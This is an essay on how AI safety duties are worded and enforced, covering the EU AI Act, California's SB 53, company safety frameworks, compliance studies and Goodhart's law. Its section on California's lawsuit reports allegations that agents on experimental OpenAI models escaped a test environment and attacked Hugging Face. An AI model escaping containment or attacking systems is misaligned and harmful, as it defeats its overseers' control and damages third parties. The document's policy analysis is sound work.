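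### Europe's wait for technical standards

The EU made its broad requirements binding. The AI Act treats systems as high-risk if they serve sensitive purposes, such as recruitment, credit scoring or border control, or are safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices. Providers must manage risks until the remaining ones are "acceptable", use data that are "sufficiently representative", and design systems so that people can oversee them effectively. For a large company, breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

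The Act's drafters expected European standards bodies to help companies interpret these phrases by writing technical standards. Schuett and colleagues explain that a provider that followed these standards would benefit from a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities would presume it had met the corresponding legal requirement. Following a technical standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't must show in another way that its system complies.

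The European Commission requested the technical standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that date. In November 2025, with the main documents still unfinished, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements. The start date moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for the sensitive uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

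Supporters of rules can fairly cite this as evidence. The duties were already law, and companies could in theory have complied with them as written, but lawmakers were unwilling to enforce the broad wording until somebody had supplied the details. While the delay lasts, the public gets neither the flexibility of a principle nor the protection of a rule.

The EU case is weaker evidence against Schuett and colleagues, because the EU didn't follow their plan. They warned against excessive detail even in technical standards, and noted that standards bodies can be slow when many interests have to agree. They also confined their argument to a few wealthy developers. The EU's high-risk requirements cover a far larger group, including small software firms that can't afford a legal department to work out what "sufficiently representative" means. Schuett and colleagues assumed that companies can live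 with uncertainty, but they didn't mean this to apply to such firms. For general-purpose models, the EU relied on a code of practice that developers helped draft.

### Who benefits from a vague duty

Decker notes that small firms may face disproportionate costs in working out what a broad goal requires, while large firms can spread the cost over more business. Industry can also move early to define a vague phrase in a way that suits it. A regulator without its own experts may come to rely on the companies, or on consultants they have hired, to define good practice.

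Braithwaite points out that detailed rules have a similar bias, because only people with expensive advisers can find their way through them. The objection that large companies have an advantage over small ones therefore applies about equally to rules and principles. The objection to principles is stronger when it concerns companies' advantage over regulators. In a dispute over whether a developer tested its model adequately, the developer knows how many methods it tried, which of them raised the score and when it stopped, while the regulator knows only what the developer has told it. This advantage matters less under a fixed rule, because the parties argue about a narrower set of facts.

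Schuett and colleagues would reply that the developer should have to make the case for safety, and that judging such a case is much easier than writing the rules. That is true for some faults. A competent official reading the case can notice that an argument doesn't follow or that a test used too few questions, but not that the developer ran an experiment and left it out. Finding that omission takes access to the company's records and staff, so a legislature that chooses principles needs to grant inspection powers in the same law.

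## The case for making companies write and follow their own rules

An AI developer usually knows more about its models than any regulator does, which makes it harder for a regulator to enforce a broad principle. A third approach tries to use the developer's knowledge by legally requiring it to write detailed safety rules for itself and then holding it to them.

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes three points at which a regulator can intervene. The law can control how a company acts, for example by requiring a particular filter on a factory chimney, or it can control the result by limiting the smoke that comes out. The third option, management-based regulation, controls how the company plans. The law lists what a plan must contain, such as an analysis of hazards, steps to reduce them and a procedure for correcting failures, and the company fills in the detail.

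American food law works this way. Meat inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to adopt a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. A plant maps its production, finds the points where it can remove or reduce a hazard, and sets a limit for each one. If it decides that its cold room must stay below a certain temperature, it has to monitor the temperature, keep records and correct the cause of any failure. The company chose the limit, but an inspector can hold the company to it, so the broad aim of safe food has become a measurable obligation.

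Coglianese and Lazer expect the approach to work best where results are hard to measure and companies vary too much for one prescribed method to suit them all. If a regulator can measure the result cheaply, it should usually just limit the result. Frontier AI clearly meets the first condition, because catastrophes, like serious chemical accidents, are rare. It may also meet the second, even with only a handful of developers, because Coglianese and Lazer also count change over time, and a testing method that suits this year's models may not suit next year's.

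### When the plan is only paperwork

A company has to pay for planning before it knows whether the plan will be worth carrying out. Coglianese and Lazer use this to work out what the law needs to enforce.

| Does the company expect planning to pay for itself? | Does carrying out the plan turn out to pay? | What the law has to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Planning |
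| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan |
| No | No | Both |

A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals relies on what the table's second row describes. It requires firms to plan how to use fewer of these chemicals, but not to carry out the plans, which stay confidential. Even so, in a survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities had carried out at least some of the projects they identified, presumably because many of these saved money.

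Frontier safety probably belongs in the last row much of the time. A developer benefits from avoiding a scandal, but a safeguard that delays a release costs it revenue, and most of the safeguard's benefit goes to other people. The regulator then has to judge the plan, because the company could write one that is cheap to follow. It also has to observe the company's conduct, because the company could write an excellent plan and ignore it.

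The food programme had trouble with both in its early years. The Food and Drug Administration, which covers fish, inspected processors only once a year and usually examined a single product line. In about half of these inspections that line wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most fish processors still had plans that didn't comply. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but they could assess only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in its two largest inspection offices thought they might need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas.

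An AI regulator would have far fewer plans to read, but it would need staff who can recognise a bad one, which is closer to the difficulty in the meat plants.

### California's Senate Bill 53

California's law follows an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) summed up as "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning. A government that regulates AI too early may entrench bad policies, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. So the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check what the companies say. The evidence should also help lawmakers write better rules later. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, similarly regards mandatory transparency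 as the right starting point when technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

Developers that train a model above the law's computing threshold must report critical safety incidents, publish basic facts about new models, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Those with annual revenues above $500 million must also write a safety framework.

The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, according to the statute's text in AGORA. They include the developer's capability thresholds, safeguards, review before release or extensive internal use, security for unreleased model weights, and response to incidents. Another is the risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The word "approaches" gives developers a lot of discretion. For instance, a developer must describe how it approaches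 using third parties to assess its models, but the statute doesn't require any particular amount of outside assessment.

Two provisions make a company's own framework enforceable. One requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The other allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if the developer fails to comply with it. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will have two weeks to test every new model before release. California law doesn't otherwise require those two weeks, but the developer would break the law by giving the laboratory only one.

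The law also produces some evidence of compliance. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its own. It may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but must explain the redactions where it can and keep the full text for five years. The law bars retaliation against employees who work on these risks and report violations to the Attorney General.

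A developer can change its framework at any time. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, so a change could apparently take effect before the public learns of it.

The public doesn't see the incident reports that developers send to the Office of Emergency Services under the 15-day deadline, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, though, the office must produce an anonymised annual summary of them.

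The fine alone is a weak deterrent. Only the Attorney General can sue for it, and it applies only to large developers. The maximum for one violation, $1 million, is at most 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a company carries out a costly plan only if ignoring it would cost more. If the state has an even chance of proving a single violation, the expected penalty is at most $500,000, and a week's delay to a flagship model could easily cost more. However, a court might find several violations, and the publicity might hurt the company more than the fine.

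Verification is also weaker than the slogan suggests. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and predicts that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The statute provides for no routine inspections or mandatory audits, which supports this reading.

California has started to fill the gap. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes two newly signed laws. One sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors. If companies choose and pay their auditors, though, the auditors have some incentive to be lenient, and the regulator then has to check them too. Coglianese and Lazer noticed this problem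 in other fields.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is stricter than California's law on some easily measured points. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The Illinois law covers transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A company that operates in several states will probably organise its reporting around the shortest deadline, so New York's 72 hours may matter more in practice than California's 15 days.

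*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an emerging but imperfect consensus. Governments still disagree about scope and key definitions, and such details have often held up legislation.

### How much detail to require

*Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail in safety frameworks among the choices California makes as it implements the law. Coglianese and Lazer describe the trade-off. Massachusetts told firms to evaluate "appropriate" ways of using fewer toxic chemicals, which gives an inspector very little to check. The federal rules on chemical accidents list eight matters that operating procedures must address, from initial start-up to emergency shutdown, so an inspector can tell whether one is missing. But as a regulator adds detail, companies lose the freedom to adapt their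 plans, which was a main reason for letting them write the plans.

The EU faced this choice when it drew up its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The AI Act gives developers of the most capable models a broad duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which are large-scale harms these models could cause. The Code explains how developers can meet that duty. Signing it is voluntary, like following a technical standard.

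Independent experts wrote the Code in several rounds. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024), from December 2024, had three layers. Commitments set out general aims, measures specified what a developer would do about them, and key performance indicators would track whether it was doing so. The drafters had in mind conditional promises, in which a developer would put certain safeguards in place if a model had a certain dangerous capability. Indicators would track those safeguards. A hypothetical indicator for outside testing might record how many working days independent testers had with a model before its release.

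The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) called the indicators, some numerical and others qualitative, "preliminary examples". Aware that companies might game them, the drafters wanted indicators to be "robust against misspecification or any attempts of circumvention" and tried to avoid unnecessary proxies. They also expected the AI Office, which supervises these models for the EU, to keep watching for indicators that companies could get around.

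At that stage the drafters expected the final Code to contain more detailed indicators, but the third draft, in March 2025, removed the indicators. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) attributes the third draft's improvements to feedback on the previous one and describes "a more streamlined structure", but gives no specific reason for dropping the indicators.

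There is a reasonable case for the removal. Schuett and colleagues, including Markus Anderljung, who was a vice-chair of the Code, argue against fixing test methods too early, and their argument also applies to indicators. But common indicators would have let the AI Office compare developers, which is harder when each chooses its own measures.

The final Code, which the Commission published in July 2025, still calls for measurable criteria, but developers supply most of them. For each systemic risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its current model has not reached. The Code does not say where the thresholds should be. The signatory then sets out the safeguards it expects to need and sends the AI Office its framework and a report on each model.

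It is more prescriptive about incidents, requiring initial reports within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. A developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, even if nobody has been hurt. California's definition of an incident is narrower and leaves out thefts in which nobody is hurt.

### OpenAI and the meaning of its own framework

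California's law had an early test within six weeks of taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. That framework calls for special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards and had therefore broken the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

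OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It argued that the framework required the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy. The company admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

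The critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode didn't find the wording ambiguous, and the Midas Project thought OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked the relevant autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI had said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests.

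The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no outcome seems to have become public. Under the statute, a developer has a defence if it made a false statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances, but this defence doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework. If a court accepted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading might reduce the penalty but wouldn't obviously excuse the breach. The statute has no rule on who should benefit when a framework is ambiguous. Courts often interpret unclear contract wording against the party that wrote it, and a similar rule here would give developers a good reason to write clearly.

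The Midas Project made a second allegation in September 2026, after OpenAI released its Astra models. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and the group said OpenAI had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This allegation should be easier to settle than the earlier complaint because anyone can look for a published assessment, although people may still disagree about whether a particular document counts as one.

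When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, it relied on much older and broader law. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July and then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by saying it ran such tests under strict control and with constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

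The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not Senate Bill 53, though an unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute. The broader laws were useful for a case like this because, under Senate Bill 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. An attack that damages only computer systems would have to qualify on other grounds, such as the model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

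### Whether companies will promise less

If the law punishes companies for breaking their own promises, they may make weaker ones. Coglianese and Lazer use an example to show why this could also lead companies to look less carefully for risks.

Suppose a company believes that a planning exercise has a 10% chance of revealing a change that would save it $1 million. That chance is worth $100,000, so the company will plan if planning costs less than that. Now suppose planning also has a 10% chance of revealing a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator would force the company to spend $2 million on it. This lowers the expected value of planning by $200,000, to minus $100,000, so the company no longer wants to plan. For an AI developer, planning includes searching for dangerous capabilities, and a developer that has promised expensive safeguards for any it finds has a reason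 not to search very hard.

Coglianese and Lazer conclude that a law that enforces plans also has to require planning and make it transparent. Senate Bill 53 does both to some extent, so a large developer can't avoid enforcement by having no framework, but it can write a vague one. A promise to test for biological risks "using appropriate methods" carries much less legal risk than a promise to run a named test with specified tools and to stop the release if the model scores above a certain level.

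Some signs suggest that developers are responding in this way. xAI removed the numerical criterion for accepting weapons risk from its framework in June 2026, six months after the law took effect. That is what the objection predicts, although xAI may have had other reasons, such as deciding that the figure was a poor measure. Anthropic wrote a separate framework for complying with the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that can go beyond legal requirements. The company can therefore set ambitious goals without risking a penalty each time it misses one, but the law may not enforce them. Anthropic still can't make materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they appear in.

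Disclosure may discourage developers from weakening their frameworks. A developer that does so has to publish the new text and justify the change, and critics can compare that text with the old version and with competitors' frameworks. This scrutiny might embarrass a company that cares about its reputation for safety. It would do less to restrain a company that doesn't, which is probably the kind the public most needs the law to restrain.

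Massachusetts largely avoided the problem by keeping toxics plans confidential and not enforcing them, so that a firm could write frankly without legal risk. That worked reasonably well where using fewer chemicals also saved money, but a safeguard that only costs money needs some enforcement. In the EU, a developer that promises little in its framework still has the AI Act's broad duty to mitigate systemic risks, and the regulator can object that the promises don't meet it. The California legislature wrote in its findings that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but it didn't make due care a separate duty.

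Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the law's minimum as very low. He said a company basically has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it. In November 2026, the Governor of California published recommendations that would raise this minimum. If the legislature adopted them, the state would set baseline requirements for all AI companies, and independent testers would check their models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies could still write the details of their plans, but the plans would have to meet the state's baseline.

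The state would then have to know enough to set the minimum, and its lack of knowledge was one reason for asking companies to write the rules. The state could start with requirements that take less expertise to set. Officials don't need to know how dangerous a model is to require that outside testers get two weeks with it before release.

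## Whether specific commitments are kept more often than vague ones

It is hard to know whether companies keep a specific promise, such as two weeks of outside testing, more reliably than a vaguer promise to "work closely with outside experts". Decker's review for the UK government found little systematic research comparing goals with rules, and noted that regulators rarely use a pure version of either. Studies of AI commitments mostly count how many duties companies or agencies have fulfilled, without separating specific duties from vague ones. Rough comparisons using their data show no clear advantage for specific duties. A study of biodiversity targets does find an advantage, but specific wording may not be the cause.

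### Scores for company promises

In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, covering areas such as testing, security and public reporting. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The commitments didn't explain what would count as keeping them, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a point wherever a company had published enough evidence. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

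Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where most got zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, apparently because it records Palantir's score inconsistently. The next weakest area, at 34%, was rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The strongest, at 92%, was marking AI-generated audio and images, but companies that made no such products got those points automatically.

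These figures don't show that companies keep specific promises more often. Companies scored 34% on rewarding outsiders for finding flaws in AI systems, a fairly specific act, but averaged 55% on four indicators that Wang and colleagues call exceptionally broad: empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. Part of the gap arose because the researchers gave credit on the broad indicators for any constructive step. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Salesforce had a programme that paid outsiders for finding flaws, but got no point because it didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

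A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and some companies have good reasons to keep security details private. Companies could also score points without changing what they did. All sixteen reported what their models can do, which they would presumably have advertised anyway.

Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 75.6% of them. They would have agreed on about half if each had awarded points at random to 53% of the items. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording, and recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and what evidence would show it has been met. That would make commitments easier to score, but these data don't show whether companies would keep more of them.

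By November 2025, eight of the twenty signatories to the 2024 Seoul commitments had not published the safety framework they had promised, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. That promise is much harder to check because the companies set the thresholds themselves.

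In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve published frameworks against risk-management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted every leading practice found among its competitors would score only 54%. These scores grade documents against an outside ideal, whereas the 60% of signatories that published a framework is a share of companies, so comparing 60% with 18% does not show that companies keep specific promises three times as often. Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks' wording is often too vague to tell whether companies have kept the commitments in them.

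*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests that companies could turn vague commitments into controls, specific procedures that a reviewer can check. For instance, a promise to secure model weights might become a rule that two named people must approve every request for access. The paper argues that controls might increase compliance because they are easier for staff to follow, which is plausible but only a prediction.

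### Deadlines for government agencies

American law on the government's own use of AI allows a closer comparison, because the same documents contain duties with and without deadlines. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, tracked 45 requirements from two executive orders and the AI in Government Act of 2020. All were legally binding. The researchers searched public records in late 2022 for signs that agencies had carried them out, and their appendix gives these totals:

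| | Implemented | Unknown | Not implemented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties with a deadline | 7 | 12 | 7 | 26 |
| Duties without a deadline | 5 | 14 | 0 | 19 |

Agencies had verifiably implemented 27% of the duties with deadlines and 26% of those without. Under the two executive orders alone, the rate was slightly higher for duties with deadlines (7 of 22) than for those without (4 of 17). Under the Act, however, agencies missed all four deadlines.

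The table's last column, which shows failures, can leave out undated duties that an agency ignored completely. If a report was due in May and nobody could find it, the researchers could record a failure. But if the law told an agency to "consider" something and the agency left no public trace of doing so, they recorded the result as unknown. They were also lenient about lateness, and counted a report on cloud computing as implemented although it came about 16 months after its deadline.

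A duty can have a precise deadline and still be vague in other ways. One of the orders required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for regulating AI, but the official guidance didn't identify those agencies. Lawrence and colleagues estimated that there were 41. Five of them had published a plan by November 2022, eighteen months after the deadline. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section of its plan. The other order required agencies to publish inventories of their AI systems. Of 49 agencies and sub-agencies already known to use AI, 23 had not published one. The housing department declared that it had no relevant uses, though an earlier study had found some.

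Lawrence and colleagues think the main problem was a shortage of staff, expertise and committed leadership, which ambiguous instructions made worse. Clearer wording can't make up for that shortage, but it does make it easier for outsiders to point out when an agency hasn't complied. After the researchers released their findings in December 2022, at least eight agencies published an inventory or an explanation. We can't be sure the criticism caused this, but it would have been harder to criticise an agency for failing to "consider" something.

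A later audit, Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025), examined newer requirements for agencies to appoint a Chief AI Officer and publish a compliance plan. Anyone can check whether an agency has done either, so even perfect compliance would not show how well agencies had met vaguer duties.

### Biodiversity targets

The closest test outside AI concerns 20 biodiversity targets that governments adopted in Aichi, Japan, in 2010, most of them due by 2020. Some parts of the targets are numerical and others are very broad. In *Relating characteristics of global biodiversity targets to reported progress*, Green, Buchanan and colleagues (2019) divided the targets into 54 elements. They asked 49 experts to rate each element from 0 to 10 on qualities such as how measurable, realistic, ambitious and unambiguous it was, then compared the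 ratings with two international assessments of progress.

The world had made more progress on the more measurable elements. Each extra point for measurability was associated with about two and a half times the odds of being in a higher category of progress. Unambiguous elements also saw more progress. Realism had the strongest link with progress, while ambition had no clear link.

The measurable elements may instead have made more progress because they were easier to achieve, as the result for realism suggests. Elements that scored well on one quality often scored well on others, and Green and colleagues tested each quality separately, so measurability could be associated with progress without causing it. The experts also gave their ratings in 2018, four years after one of the progress assessments came out, so knowing which elements had advanced may have influenced which ones they thought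 realistic. And the analysis had to leave out as many as nine of the 54 elements because their progress was unknown, and these probably included some of the least measurable. Green and colleagues call their results indicative and did not investigate the cause.

Target 11 called for governments to conserve 17% of the world's land and 10% of its coastal and marine areas, and for these protected areas to be well managed, well connected and important for biodiversity. Governments were on track to reach the figure for land but unlikely to achieve the broader aims. They had often protected remote, mountainous places that were under little pressure, so some of the land counted towards the target but did little to help threatened species.

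By the end, governments had met few of the targets' elements of either kind. Dialogue Earth reported that the world had achieved seven of the 60 criteria for success. Another 38 showed some improvement, and 13 showed none or had got worse.

### When inspectors agree about broad standards

Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, found evidence that nursing home inspectors agree more often about broad duties than specific ones, contrary to what supporters of measurable duties usually assume. Australia adopted 31 broad standards for its nursing homes in 1987, including a "homelike environment" and respect for residents' dignity. American homes had more than 500 federal requirements by 1986, and state rules often took the total above a thousand. The Braithwaites were at first rather embarrassed by how vague the Australian standards were.

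They and their colleagues tested the standards by sending an extra inspector with the official team to a sample of 50 Australian homes. The inspector and the team rated each standard on a three-point scale before conferring. Their ratings for a homelike environment matched in 88% of homes, and their total scores had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect.

American inspectors agreed much less. In Tennessee, two teams visited the same 21 homes a day apart, and the second team cited only 25% of the regulations that the first cited. In Wisconsin, state and federal inspectors agreed on 8% of 437 deficiencies, though about a month passed between their visits. The best American result was 58%, in a study of 13 homes where, as in Australia, both sets of inspectors visited at the same time.

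These percentages exaggerate the difference because the American figures count agreement only on violations that at least one team cited, while the Australian figures also count agreement that a home met a standard. If two teams check a home against 500 rules and each cites 20 violations, five of which are the same, they agree on five of the 35 violations cited, or 14%. But they also agree that the home met the other 465 rules, so they agree on 94% of all the rules. Braithwaite and Braithwaite partly answer this objection by pointing out that Australian inspectors agreed about failures as often as about passes, and that fewer than half the homes passed 12 of the 31 standards.

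There are also good reasons why broad standards might produce more agreement. A team can discuss 31 standards one at a time, and the Australian teams had to list the good and bad points under each and explain their ratings to the home's managers, which nobody could do for 500 rules. American inspectors forgot some rules and cited others out of habit. When they found a problem, they looked for a rule to cite it under, and often several would fit, so detailed rules gave them more discretion. One team found the food in a home so bad that it needed a proper investigation, which the team didn't have time for, so it marked every dietary rule as met in order to leave the matter to a specialist two weeks later.

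The Australian inspectors also relied more on what residents told them. Two inspectors can agree on whether residents like their food, even if they may never agree on what counts as nice food. The Australians were also free to follow up signs of neglect. Until 1990, American inspectors had to choose residents at random for closer checks, and some cheated to include a resident they were worried about.

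It isn't clear, though, that broad wording produced this result. Australia's standards were few as well as broad, and 93% of the country's directors of nursing had taken a course on them. In an early American study, teams using a research measure with only 11 criteria reached a respectable reliability of 0.78, which suggests that the number of standards may matter more than how broad they are. The Braithwaites warn that the samples were small and that their hypothesis "may simply not be true".

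Two inspectors can agree and both be wrong if neither looks closely. American inspectors checked how staff gave out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more, a problem that the initial Australian visits missed. The research also doesn't contradict the biodiversity result, because it measured how consistently inspectors judged homes and didn't test whether homes complied more with broad standards than with specific ones.

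The Australian example does show that a vague duty can be checkable. The inspectors could walk around the building, question staff and talk to residents, while the people who scored the White House commitments had only public documents. An AI regulator that relied on broad duties would probably need inspection powers and a fairly short list of duties.

### What a compliance rate can hide

Suppose companies make 100 specific promises and 100 vague ones, and keep 60 of each. If researchers found public evidence for 90% of the kept specific promises but only half of the kept vague ones, they would report compliance rates of 54% and 30%, even though companies kept both kinds equally often. Scoring vague promises generously would bias the result in the opposite direction, as probably happened with the White House commitments.

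Even with better scoring, the comparison would still be biased by the choice of which duties to make specific. People find it easier to put a number on something they already know how to do, and a company writing its own framework can pick a figure that its models already meet. If specific promises are a sign of good faith, companies may keep them because of their intentions rather than the wording. Sometimes the bias instead makes specific duties look less likely to be kept. If lawmakers write detailed reporting rules because they expect companies to withhold information, the specific duties will be the ones that companies most want to avoid.

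A high compliance rate is also weak evidence of reduced harm. The Department of Energy published its plan, but the entries were "None" throughout, so it is unlikely to have protected anybody. New York City's law requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools raises the same concern.

### A better test

A government could separate these explanations by giving different organisations the same duty in different words. For example, it could tell a randomly selected half of its agencies to publish, by 1 June, a list of every AI system they use and what each one is for, and tell the other half to "be open about their use of AI". Random selection prevents the specific duty from going mainly to agencies that would find it easy.

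Auditors with access to internal records would then measure the share of each agency's AI systems that the public can find out about. They would not know which wording the agency had received, so they could not hold the two groups to different standards of evidence.

The government could also tell a random half of each group to expect an audit. If specific wording helped only the agencies that expected one, it probably works by making breaches easier to catch. If it helped the others just as much, it more likely works by making it clear to staff what to do. Another group with no new duty would show how much agencies disclose anyway. The auditors would also need to track an outcome, such as how many wrongful decisions people got corrected, to learn whether disclosure did any good.

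If 40% of agencies disclosed everything under the broad duty and 60% did so under the specific one, the experiment would need nearly 100 agencies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Lawrence and colleagues identified 220 agencies and sub-agencies that the inventory requirement might cover, which is just enough to compare the two wordings but not enough to also study the effect of audits with much confidence.

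There are far too few frontier developers for this design. Instead, each developer could be randomly assigned specific wording for some aims and broad wording for others. Twelve developers and ten aims would give 120 cases, but these would provide less information than 120 separate companies because a developer that neglects one duty is likely to neglect others. Legislators might reasonably object to giving competitors different legal duties, so voluntary commitments would be an easier place to start.

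Researchers could test this with less work by using the data they already have. They could ask experts who have not seen the White House scores to estimate how hard each of the 30 indicators is to meet, then compare specific and vague indicators of similar difficulty. The comparison would still miss some differences between the duties, but it would show whether specific promises do better even when they are no easier to keep.

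## Why a measure stops tracking its aim once it becomes a target

A company can do exactly what it promised without reducing the risk that the promise was meant to address. For example, it may pass a test whose results are a poor guide to safety because people changed their behavior once the results mattered to them. An economist and a psychologist each described this problem in the 1970s, in what are now called Goodhart's law and Campbell's law.

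### Two laws and where they came from

Charles Goodhart worked at the Bank of England when central banks, which couldn't set inflation directly, began trying to control it by setting targets for the amount of money in the economy. Each tended to pick the measure of money that had tracked national income most reliably. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that central banks had picked. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that any statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account, he describes this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The version most people now quote, written by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997, leaves out Goodhart's "tend": "When a measure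 becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more likely it is to distort the activity it is supposed to monitor.

An experiment in Texarkana illustrates both effects. Private contractors gave extra teaching to children who were behind at school, and their pay depended on how much each child's test score rose. The contractors taught the children the answers to questions on the final test. The scores stopped measuring what the children knew, and teaching time went into memorising answers. The contractors replied, correctly, that the agreed goal had been higher scores on that one test. Campbell admitted that most of the evidence for the law was anecdotal, but took it seriously.

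### Four ways for a measure to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which a measure stops tracking its aim: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Only the adversarial mechanism requires someone whose goals differ from the regulator's, so a measure can mislead even when everyone involved is honest.

Regressional failure comes from luck. Suppose a health regulator ranks surgeons by how many of their patients die. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of targets in the English health service, points out that death rates are about 2%, so a single extra death can transform a surgeon's results for the year. If 100 equally good surgeons each performed 100 operations at that level of risk, on average about 13 would have no deaths and about five would have five or more. A regulator that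 rewarded the first group and investigated the second would be responding to chance.

The size of the error is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let a score be true quality plus random noise, where the two are independent, both follow a normal distribution, and the noise averages zero. Then:

expected quality = average + [quality variance ÷ (quality variance + noise variance)] × (score − average)

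If the two variances are equal, the fraction in brackets is one half. When the average is 50 and the top scorer gets 70, that scorer's expected quality is 60, because only half of the 20-point lead is likely to be real. The top scorer still has the highest expected quality, but a regulator that needs a true quality of 70 probably won't get it. Averaging four independent tests cuts the noise variance to a quarter, which raises the fraction to four fifths, so a scorer that averages 70 across them has an expected quality of 66.

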